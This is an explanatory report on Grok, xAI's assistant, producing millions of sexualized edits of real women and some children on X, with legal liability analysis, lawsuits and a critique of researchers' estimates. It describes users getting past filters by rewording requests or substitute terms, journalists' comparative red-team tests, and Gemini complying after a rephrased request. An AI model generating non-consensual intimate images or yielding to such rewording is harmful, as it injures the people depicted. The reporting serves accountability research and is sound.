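# Illegal and harmful output from consumer AI assistants, and who is liable for it

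## What makes a chatbot's output unlawful, and who could answer for it?

General-purpose assistants are chatbots that companies sell or offer to the public for many uses, from answering questions to making pictures. Some of their output is unlawful, and some is lawful but still harms the people it depicts. The subject drew wide attention at the turn of 2026, when users of the social network X used its built-in assistant, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real people, some of them children, into sexual images. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in a matter of days. Grok's developer, xAI, now belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Regulators, state attorneys general and people shown in the images have since acted against the company, mostly under laws that predate such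 tools.

In a typical case, a user replies to a stranger's photograph on X and asks Grok to change the clothing. Grok edits the photograph and posts the result in the same thread, where anyone can see it. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, described such a case in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, she posted a picture of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she noticed strangers asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini, and assumed it would not work. Soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating, and when she protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones. Other users, not Yukari, made the requests, software that xAI had built produced the pictures, and X displayed them publicly.

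### From request to published picture

Users on X can reach the image tools by tagging Grok's account in a post or pressing an "edit image" button, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI and X. The text and any photograph then go to an image model. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes one such model, Aurora, which the company has since replaced. xAI trained Aurora on billions of examples from the internet to predict the next token, a small unit of text or image, from the ones before it. The model builds a new picture piece by piece from a written description. Given a photograph as well, it can keep the face and setting and fill in the rest. It has no information about the body under a dress, so it generates a plausible one; Yukari spoke of feeling shame for "a body that is not even mine".

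A company's software may change a user's request before it reaches the model. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over sexualized images of her. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), she says the company admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". If that is true, xAI's software wrote part of the request as well as generating the images.

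A company can decide what to allow at several stages of generating an image. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company screens the training data for ChatGPT's image tool for explicit material. It checks the written request before generation begins, then checks any uploaded photograph together with the request, because an innocent photograph and a mild request can together produce a harmful edit. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes a statement of 23 November 2026 in which xAI says that it also screens every prompt and every finished image, acts against offending accounts and notifies the police.

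Grok's operators also chose to publish what it produces. Other image generators generally do not post their output to the internet automatically, as Tech Policy Press points out. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making a sexual fake of a stranger used to take four steps, each requiring some effort: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. On X, the tool, the photograph and the audience are in one place, so a user can complete all four steps with a single reply. xAI had earlier offered its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, as a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

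### Plain requests and deliberate circumvention

Regular output is what a system produces in response to plain requests in ordinary use, without technical skill or special effort by the user. Circumvention is a deliberate attempt to defeat a safeguard, which is any measure a company adopts to keep its system from producing forbidden material.

How easily a user obtained the output affects blame because it helps show what the developer could have foreseen and prevented. If a plain request was enough, routine testing before release would probably have exposed the problem, so the company probably either did not test or released the product anyway. If a user spent hours defeating filters that otherwise worked, the user's own wrongdoing contributed far more to the result. That weakens a case against the company but does not necessarily end it, because a court may still ask whether the developer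 should have expected such attacks.

xAI has consistently placed itself on the circumvention side of this line. In January 2026 Musk wrote that Grok makes images only on request and refuses anything illegal, though "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might at times do something unexpected, as TechRadar quoted him. The November statement describes the people who tried to make such material as "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". In July xAI went to a federal court in Texas and sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had engineered prompts to defeat those safeguards and generate sexual images of children. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, calls it what is understood to be the first case of an AI company suing a user over its own system's output.

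Yukari's experience does not fit that account. The requests that Reuters reviewed were mostly short instructions in everyday words. Reuters contrasted them with older "nudifier" programs, which sat on niche websites or Telegram channels and usually required some effort or payment. The state of Oregon, which sued xAI and X in November, alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters, outside evaluation and red-teaming, the practice of having testers attack a system before release. No court has yet ruled on those allegations. Both accounts may well be true of different images, but a suit against one determined user is poor evidence of what thousands of others obtained simply by asking. xAI also says it tightened its protections during 2026, so a request that worked on New Year's Day may have taken real effort by the summer.

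Some conduct falls in between, such as rewording a request after the chatbot refuses it. This takes no technical skill, but the user can hardly claim ignorance of the company's rules.

### Four kinds of image

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children that the law forbids. The definition, including whether it covers AI-made images, differs by country. A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude image of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. In the cases covered here, AI is usually involved. Nudification is the use of software to alter a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears nude or nearly nude. The result is CSAM if the person is a child, or a non-consensual intimate image if the person is an adult who did not consent.

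The strictest laws apply to sexual images made by altering photographs of real children. The child is recognizable, and the picture can harm them even though nobody abused them to make it. A Pennsylvania man was sentenced in 2024 to almost eight years in prison for making and keeping such images of child celebrities, Fox News reported.

Sexual images of a wholly invented child are harder to legislate against because they show no real victim. A ban needs another justification, such as that the material feeds demand or that investigators struggle to tell it from photographs of real abuse. British law treats a realistic invented image much as it treats a photograph. The United States Constitution protects some invented images that are not obscene.

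For sexualized images of real adults, the question is whether the person consented, which the image itself does not show. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 public conversations in which Grok had produced a sexualized image on request. In 57 of them, users presented themselves as the person pictured. In the other 1,469, they wrote about someone else, which makes consent unlikely but does not rule it out. Age is also hard to judge from a photograph. Reuters could not immediately establish the ages of most of the women whom users had targeted, so some images that appear to show adults may show children. In a January post reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Musk wrote that, with the adult setting on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, with variations by region.

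Some images sexualize a person without being explicit, for instance by putting her in a bikini or changing her pose. Many statutes define an intimate image by nudity or sexual acts, so they may not cover these pictures, which are common. Among the conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 60.4% included a request for more revealing clothing and 42.2% a request to remove clothing or increase nudity, and many included both. People working from the same written instructions sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* lists "other non-consensual sexualized images" separately from intimate images and CSAM.

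This last category explains how Musk and his critics could be arguing about different images. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok, "literally zero", but TechRadar observed that nobody had made that charge. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported a different complaint, that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating xAI's own acceptable use policy.

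Countries also punish different acts. In 2024, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or view a sexually explicit deepfake, a realistic AI-made fake of a person. Britain passed a law in 2025 against creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act punishes publication, and since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images when the person depicted asks. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, the D.C. Attorney General's Office urged X to meet that requirement before it took effect. In mid-January, xAI responded to these differences in law by blocking images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Such a rule has to specify whose country's law applies, since the woman in the photograph, the user and the viewers may live under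 three different laws.

### Possible defendants and routes of liability

The user is the most obvious defendant, having chosen the victim and asked for the picture, but users are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages. The developer trained the model and set its limits. The platform put the tool beside other people's photographs and spread the results. Baltimore's suit names the xAI companies as developers and X Corp. as the platform, along with SpaceX, although xAI had bought X Corp. in March 2025 and SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI in February 2026. The distinction between developer and platform matters even under common ownership, because some legal duties fall on whoever makes a product and others on whoever hosts content. For example, the United States statute known as Section 230 shields online services from liability for content provided by someone else, but it is unsettled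 whether it protects a company whose own software made the picture.

App stores are the furthest removed of the parties that might be liable, since they distribute the app but neither make nor host the images. Women's and children's advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to drop Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026), though this demand was not a legal claim.

More than one of these parties can be liable for the same picture, and by different routes.

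| Route | Who brings the case | What that party must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | A public prosecutor | The defendant committed a forbidden act, such as making or sharing the image, with the state of mind that the offence requires |
| Regulation | A regulator | The company failed in a duty that a statute places on it, whether or not one victim can trace an injury to the failure |
| Tort | The injured person | In negligence, the defendant owed the person care, fell short of it and so caused harm; privacy torts have their own tests |
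| Product liability | The injured person | The product had a defect, which may lie in its design, and the defect caused the injury |
| Consumer protection | Usually a state or city, sometimes a consumer | The company misled consumers or dealt with them unfairly |
| Data protection | The person concerned, or a data regulator | The company was responsible for how someone used personal data, and that use broke the rules |

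Criminal law is easiest to apply to the user, because a person who asks for an illegal image generally knows they are doing so, while a company's knowledge is harder to prove. Regulation targets the platform. For example, the European Commission has opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

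American states and cities have favored consumer protection claims. Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon all argue that xAI and X promised more safety than they delivered. Under this argument, a company's rules for users, such as xAI's ban on sexualizing children, become evidence of what it led the public to expect. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice, which is close to claiming that the product was defectively designed. Baltimore also argues that Grok "functions as the creator of these images" because users have to provide so little input.

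xAI's answer in London is that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It offers this as a defense to the data protection half of Asato's claim, where responsibility turns on who decided how and why to use her data. The argument is strongest if Grok merely carried out what users typed, and the alleged rewriting of requests would undercut it. The other half of her claim is for misuse of private information, a British privacy tort. Here xAI says that it removed the images of her that broke its terms, and that sensible viewers would recognize the rest as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so that she could have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. That defense depends on the pictures looking false, and it would do less for the company against someone whose fake could pass for a photograph. Asato wants the court to order permanent technical measures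 that stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. xAI says she is not entitled to such an order.

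## What did Grok produce, and how much of it?

Reports began to appear in May 2025 that X users were getting Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. The practice drew worldwide attention about seven months later. In August 2025, xAI launched Grok Imagine with a "Spicy Mode" for adult content. OECD's *xAI's Grok Imagine Sparks Controversy with Adult Content Generation Feature* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, noted that the tool could make deepfakes of celebrities and that harmful content was already circulating.

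Most measurements of Grok's output cover X, where researchers can collect and count the pictures that Grok's account posts. Pictures made on the Grok website and app stay private unless the user shares a link, so outsiders see only a small part of them.

### The surge and xAI's restrictions

*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's claim that Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. Requests to undress people rose through the month. On 28 December, Grok's account apologized for sexualizing two girls aged roughly 12 to 16, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a few days later the account posted about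 "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. Grok generates its posts in response to users, so neither post is good evidence of what xAI's staff knew or did.

Grok's image output on X rose fourteenfold after Musk shared a picture on 31 December that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), the New York Times investigation, reports 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. These totals came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and cover images of every kind.

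xAI's first restriction was a paywall. From 9 January (8 January in Conger and colleagues' account), Grok told users on X that they needed a subscription to generate or edit images. The features had been free with daily limits, and the separate app stayed free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X itself also had a gap. Users without a subscription could still open the same software through the "Edit image" button, as Kotaku pointed out.

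The paywall reduced the number of images, but anyone willing to pay could still ask for the same kinds. AI Forensics found that verified users, in practice paying subscribers, accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had carried on at the same pace, the paywall alone would have removed up to 78% of the images from Grok's account. In *Grok Image Generation Governance Audit*, Lefkowitz (2026) examined 43 incidents in which users had targeted someone for sexualization. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, Lefkowitz argued that the paywall made money from the feature and left the underlying risk in place. Lefkowitz also identified substitute terms that users had adopted to get past safeguards. Because the audit covered selected incidents, it cannot show how often each kind of abuse occurred.

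On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that this applied everywhere and to all users, including paying ones. X also said it would block users from generating such images of real people in places where the law forbids them. TechSpot (2026) reported that Britain was one of those places and that users there who tried were refused.

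These measures had a visible effect on X. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to under 10% on 13 and 14 January. Much of that drop came before X's announcement or at the same time, so xAI may have begun filtering earlier, or the remaining paying users may have been requesting different images. Conger and colleagues observed that Grok's account then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app or website.

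A CBS News test on 26 January found that the new rule was not fully enforced on X either. For *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026), journalists uploaded a photograph of a reporter who had agreed to take part and asked for revealing edits. Grok complied in the free app and in the tool for verified users on X. The journalists ran the test from Britain and also through connections that made them appear to be in Belgium and the United States. Grok also generated a reply stating that it did not know who was in the photograph or whether that person had consented. The test used one consenting person's photograph, so it gives no failure rate, but it shows that a plain request could still succeed twelve days after the ban, including in Britain, where X had specifically promised a block.

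By 19 March xAI had put the image tools on its website and app behind a subscription too. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described a review of hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations. Dozens showed sexualized images or videos of women who had not consented, including celebrities and at least one politician. Some were animated and others photorealistic. WIRED did not submit requests of its own. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, the site hides when users made each item, so some may have predated the restrictions. Others had appeared on X only days earlier. The review is therefore firm evidence that xAI was still hosting such material in June, but somewhat weaker evidence that Grok was still producing it.

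xAI's current position is that it tightened Grok Imagine's protections after people misused it, and that it designed them to refuse requests for "explicit images of minors or real people". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes this from the company's November statement. The wording is narrower than the January pledge, which covered revealing clothing. A bikini picture is usually not explicit, so the statement leaves open whether xAI still means to block one. On 1 December New Mexico became the latest state to sue, alleging that Grok had made dozens of sexualized images of adults and children living there, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

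### Estimating the total on X

Two organizations estimated how many sexualized images Grok published during the surge. Both classified some of Grok's images and applied the share that were sexualized to the total.

Conger and colleagues analyzed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out images containing women, and another judged whether they were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the posts appeared to contain sexualized imagery of women, and 41% of 4.4 million is about 1.8 million.

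The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, started with a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to assess whether each image looked like a photograph, whether it was sexualized and how old the people in it appeared to be. CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

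The extrapolation is a single multiplication:

estimated total = (images of that kind in the sample ÷ 20,000) × all images Grok posted

CCDH's table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, or 65%, and an estimated total of 3,002,712. These figures imply that the total number of images, before rounding, was about 4.62 million, so each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample, and multiplying that by 231 gives its estimate of just over 23,000.

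The estimate of three million sexualized images is more precise than the estimate for children. It rests on almost 13,000 examples in a random sample, so chance alone would move it by only about 1% in either direction. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, and the usual margin of error for a count of that size gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Many news outlets repeated rates calculated from these estimates. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, for example, gives 190 sexualized images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds. These figures are the estimated totals averaged over eleven days, not observed rates.

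Classification errors matter more than sampling error. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for the model, a measure that combines how many of its positive labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A good overall score can conceal poor results on a rare category, and images of children made up about half a percent of the sample. CCDH had people check every image labeled as showing a child to confirm that the subject was clearly a minor. These checks would have removed adults mistaken for children but could not recover children mistaken for adults, so if the count of 101 is wrong for this reason, it is probably too low. CCDH separately estimated that Grok had made about 9,900 cartoon-style sexualized images of children, mostly anime-style.

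CCDH's figure is well above the New York Times estimate, partly because it covers two more days and includes men and children, but those differences probably do not explain the whole gap. In AI Forensics' sample from the same weeks, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same held for CCDH's sample, leaving out men would reduce its 65% to about 53%, still above the Times's 41%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in how the models separated revealing pictures from sexual ones.

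Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January. This dispute is a reason to look closely at CCDH's method. The newspaper's separate analysis used a much larger set of images and a narrower test, and still produced a figure in the millions.

Neither estimate measures consent. SpaceDaily noted that CCDH's report did not state how many images users had made without the consent of the people in them. The report's total could include swimwear photographs of a model who asked Grok to edit them herself, or a realistic picture of a woman who does not exist. The data therefore do not support headlines that described three million non-consensual images.

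### Smaller samples from the same weeks

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first large analysis to appear, examined 20,000 images that Grok posted from 25 December to 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Gemini, a Google model, labeled 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire and 2%, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger.

The 2% figure covers young people in any clothing, including harmless pictures, and it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults in most countries. Bouchaud reviewed those images by hand and found 30 (0.15% of the sample) that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. That is less than a third of the share that CCDH reported for children, but both figures may be right, because CCDH sampled later in the surge and counted sexual poses as well as clothing.

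Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, which are relevant to consent. About 95% were replies to another post, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok was not the original poster. Only about a quarter of the mentions asked for an image, so the figures describe how people use Grok in general, not just for images. But they fit a pattern Bouchaud saw in the images of minors. Typically a teenager had posted her own photograph with an innocent request, and men had replied with sexual ones.

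In one of the shorter counts, Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracks deepfakes, followed Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. They made up 85% of everything Grok generated in her data. Fortune (2026) reported that the five other leading websites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour over the same period. By Oh's count, Grok published about 85 times as many.

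Oh's figures imply a total of about 7,900 images an hour. The 4.4 million images in the New York Times investigation average more than 20,000 an hour over the nine days. Oh may have counted on a slower day, but she more likely saw only part of the account's output. In that case her hourly figure is too low, and her 85% figure is reliable only if the part she saw was typical.

Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-made content, looked through the public photo tab on Grok's account in late December and found about one non-consensual sexualized image a minute. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* calls this an observational review. CCDH's average for the following days was 190 times higher. Copyleaks looked mostly before the surge and saw only what the tab displayed, so its figure is best read as a sign that Grok was already producing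 these images continuously by then. Reuters counted requests instead of images and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January.

Conger and colleagues compare Grok with an earlier source, Mr. Deepfakes, which was one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok produced more items than that within days. The comparison is about volume and reach more than severity, because the forum's videos were explicit while many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear.

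### The website and app

The most explicit material that researchers have found came from Grok Imagine on the website and app. WIRED's January article, *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, drew on archived links to users' creations dating back to August 2025. About 800 of the links still led to an image or video. Bouchaud reviewed these for AI Forensics and judged that almost 10%, or nearly 80, showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity.

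That share can't give us an estimate for the whole service, because a link enters such a collection only if someone has shared or saved it, and people may be more likely to share explicit items than ordinary ones. AI Forensics later examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. That result also depends on which conversations outsiders could see. The organization found items that seemed to show minors and reported them to French regulators and to a French body that handles reports of child abuse material.

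A small number of private users could account for a lot of material. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action, described in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), allege that one man used Grok to make 7,000 sexually explicit images of his stepdaughter from a single photograph taken when she was 11. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, he privately made nearly a third as many images as CCDH's estimate for all sexualized images of children on X during the surge, and counts of Grok's public replies would not have included any of his.

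### What remained after the restrictions

The most careful study so far, by Fontana and colleagues, covers the period after xAI's January changes. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts created for the study to visit Grok's public replies page at random times and save the latest exchanges. They collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

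The researchers then looked for conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. An open-source AI model, Qwen3.5, read the text, compared the pictures and flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person pictured leaves 1,469, or 2.94%.

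About 42% of the model's flags were wrong. Other counts that rely mainly on a model may also be unreliable, although recognizing revealing clothing is easier than deciding what a user asked for and whether the person is real.

It is harder to rule out that the model missed true cases. The researchers had three people label 200 conversations, half of them flagged, and concluded that the model missed very little. But this sample included only 100 of the 47,398 unflagged conversations. If the model had overlooked one true case in every hundred unflagged conversations, it would have missed about 470, and the real share would be about 4%. Abusive images may also have been overrepresented among the pictures that had disappeared from 1,436 conversations, since users or moderators had probably deleted some of them.

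Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks. On most days they made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, with one peak slightly above 6%. Before the study began, X announced that it had blocked revealing edits of real people, so the block failed or did not apply in each confirmed case that involved such an edit.

#### Who asked, and for what

A small group of users obtained most of the confirmed intimate images. Of the 19,998 people who asked Grok for an image, 839 (4.2%) obtained at least one confirmed intimate image. Among them, 170 did so more than once and accounted for 56.2% of all cases. The nine most active accounted for 20.3%, an average of 34 each. Suspending repeat users could therefore have prevented much of the abuse. It would not have stopped the 669 people who appear only once, though the sample will have missed some of their other requests.

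The researchers used a second AI model to sort written summaries of the conversations into eleven overlapping categories of request. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4% of conversations, a change into a sexualized outfit in 54.1%, and the removal of clothing or more nudity in 42.2%. In 28.4%, they wanted a particular costume and often supplied a picture of it. They asked for added props, effects or other people in about a quarter of conversations, and for a different pose or camera angle in a fifth. Less often, they asked to alter the fabric (14.7%), enlarge parts of the body (10.3%), change the cut of a garment (9.9%) or modify the face (5.1%). Three-quarters of the conversations fell into two or more categories.

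Replacing clothes with swimwear, the example X used when it announced its ban, accounted for only 5.2%. Either the ban worked best against bikinis or users had moved on to other requests, but the study has no earlier data to show which. A filter that looks for words about nudity would miss many of the cases on the list, because a request to copy a costume from one picture onto a person in another may contain no sexual words.

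#### Whom they targeted

A single person was the target in 85.9% of the confirmed conversations. The researchers coded 80.9% of targets as feminine-presenting and 19.1% as masculine-presenting. Content creators made up 25.1%, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7%, adult content creators 6.2% and politicians 5.3%, with the rest in other roles. Musk was among the most frequently targeted public figures.

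The figures for number and gender are reliable, because the model agreed with human reviewers in at least 96% of the cases checked. The figures for public role are unreliable because the model assigned the right role only 52% of the time and often confused private individuals with content creators. Fontana and colleagues think the true share of private individuals may be higher than 22.7%. Given that error rate, the safest reading is that a substantial share of the targets had no public profile.

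#### Weaknesses of the study

The team relied on one person's judgment to confirm the 1,526 cases so that fewer researchers would have to look at disturbing images. Its members had disagreed over some cases in the trial round, so a stricter or looser reviewer would have produced a different total.

Because a user's wording cannot settle whether the person pictured consented, the researchers kept all 1,526 cases in their analysis of requests and targets.

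The study also covers only public replies on X. It leaves out Grok's website and app, conversations that users deleted before the researchers could collect them, and what happened to images after Grok posted them. Its 3% is a share of the collected conversations, and converting it into a number of images would require a reliable total for the same weeks.

### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

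| Source | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images on X showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Images on X showing anyone in a sexual pose, revealing clothing or sexual fluid | 65%, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Images on X showing women in a sexualized way | At least 41%, about 1.8 million |
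| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudified images on X | 85%, about 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics, for WIRED | Links archived since August 2025 | Items from the website and app showing very young-looking people in sexual activity | Almost 10% of about 800 |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations on X in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | 3.05% |

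The 65% figure for early January and the 3% figure for the spring measure different things, so the drop between them doesn't show that xAI's restrictions worked. CCDH counted images, judged only the finished picture and included ordinary swimwear. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations and required an explicit request, a real person and a picture that fulfilled the request. Their test would have given a figure below 65% for the January images, but nobody knows how far below. They state that they cannot tell whether the abuse had increased or decreased.

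AI Forensics provides the best evidence of a decline because it used the same measure in both periods, the share of Grok's images showing minimal attire. That share fell from about half around New Year to under 10% on 13 and 14 January, a drop too large to be explained by sampling. However, the later figure covers only two days of public posts, and the comparison does not include the app.

Percentages also depend on what else people were asking for. During the surge, a craze for bikini pictures increased both the number of abusive images and their share of the total. Once the craze had passed, that share could fall even if determined abusers carried on as before, because ordinary requests made up more of the total. To judge how much harm Grok caused, a person would want to know how many people were depicted without consent, but none of the studies provides that number.

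xAI could answer many of these questions from its own records of requests, refusals and images. Outside researchers have had to work around the company. X turned down a request from Fontana and colleagues for data under the DSA, which is why they used accounts of their own, probably in breach of X's rules. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, also reports that X blocked its research on sexualized images, according to Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*.

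### Sexualized images of children and CSAM

CCDH estimates that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualized images that appear to show children. This is not an estimate of CSAM, because CCDH's criteria include pictures, such as one of a child in a swimsuit, that may not meet a legal test. Depending on the jurisdiction, a court would ask whether a picture was indecent, or whether it showed sexual conduct or a sexual display of the body. Only some of the 23,000 images would meet such a test, and CCDH has published no breakdown from which to estimate how many. Bouchaud states that his report offers no legal assessment.

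Age is also uncertain. The researchers judged it from appearance, but a prosecutor may have to prove that a real person in the picture was under 18. Invented people have no actual age, and neither do the characters in the 9,900 cartoon-style images, which CCDH kept separate.

The count of CSAM on X could therefore be lower than 23,000, but the total could be higher once the website and app are included, where Bouchaud found far more explicit material. Police and child-protection records are closer to the legal definition of CSAM, but they are incomplete. By early March, Irish police had 244 open investigations into Grok images, about half of them concerning CSAM. In the United States, companies report suspected material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI does this too, but Harrison Dupré writes that more than 90% of its reports have been useless because, according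 to the center, they almost always lack key information.

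## Have other general-purpose assistants failed in the same way?

Other companies' assistants have also made sexualized pictures of real women, written erotica for accounts registered to children and given teenagers advice on harming themselves. No researcher has found another assistant publishing sexual images on a scale close to Grok's. In *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, Gold quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy fellow at Stanford, who thought the episode made xAI look more like "deepfake nude sites" than like OpenAI or Meta. Tests of sexual image edits mostly support her view, but tests on self-harm and violence do not show one company doing so much worse than the rest.

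### Sexualized edits of real people

In December 2025, shortly before the surge on X, WIRED reported that people were using Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a Reddit thread titled "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy", where users swapped prompts and techniques. According to Legal Service India, WIRED's journalists then tried both tools and found that simple prompts worked. Grok would soon produce the same kind of pictures in bulk. The main difference was that Gemini and ChatGPT did not post the results for their users.

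A few weeks later, Reuters ran the clearest side-by-side test, which the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, saying that the person shown was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. At the end of the month, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical requests they received.

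With so few requests, Grok's drop from 82% to 67% could be chance, but chance is much less likely to explain the gap between Grok and its rivals. But the reporters' stories made the test easier for the assistants than ordinary use, because a person who wants such a picture has no reason to mention that the woman in it objects. A filter might catch that detail and still allow a request that only asks to change an outfit. This may be why WIRED succeeded with ChatGPT and Gemini in December and Reuters did not in January, although OpenAI and Google may also have tightened their filters in between.

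AI Forensics tested image editors on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and small applications. Its researchers used plainly worded requests and noted that Gemini and ChatGPT block that kind of request outright, according to jitendra.co. They also set up decoy editors that recorded requests but generated nothing. The decoys received more than 1,000 submissions in one week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones sought to undress or sexualize someone, or about three in five of all submissions. People looking for an unrestricted editor are not typical ChatGPT users, but the result suggests that demand for these pictures extends well beyond X.

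Gemini's record is less consistent than ChatGPT's. In June 2026 WIRED tried prompts that put famous women in sexualized captivity scenes, like videos it had found on Grok's site. IBTimes UK reports that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the prompts, while Gemini rejected one and produced an image for another. Claude has no feature for generating or editing pictures, so its result means little here.

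The Guardian tested a different kind of unwanted edit in October 2026, after a French member of parliament posted an altered photograph of a Muslim woman without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It is unclear which software he used, if any. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), the newspaper asked four assistants to remove the hijab from a woman in an AI-made portrait. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini at first refused, citing consent, but complied once the journalists rephrased the request. Claude said it would not make such an edit even if it could.

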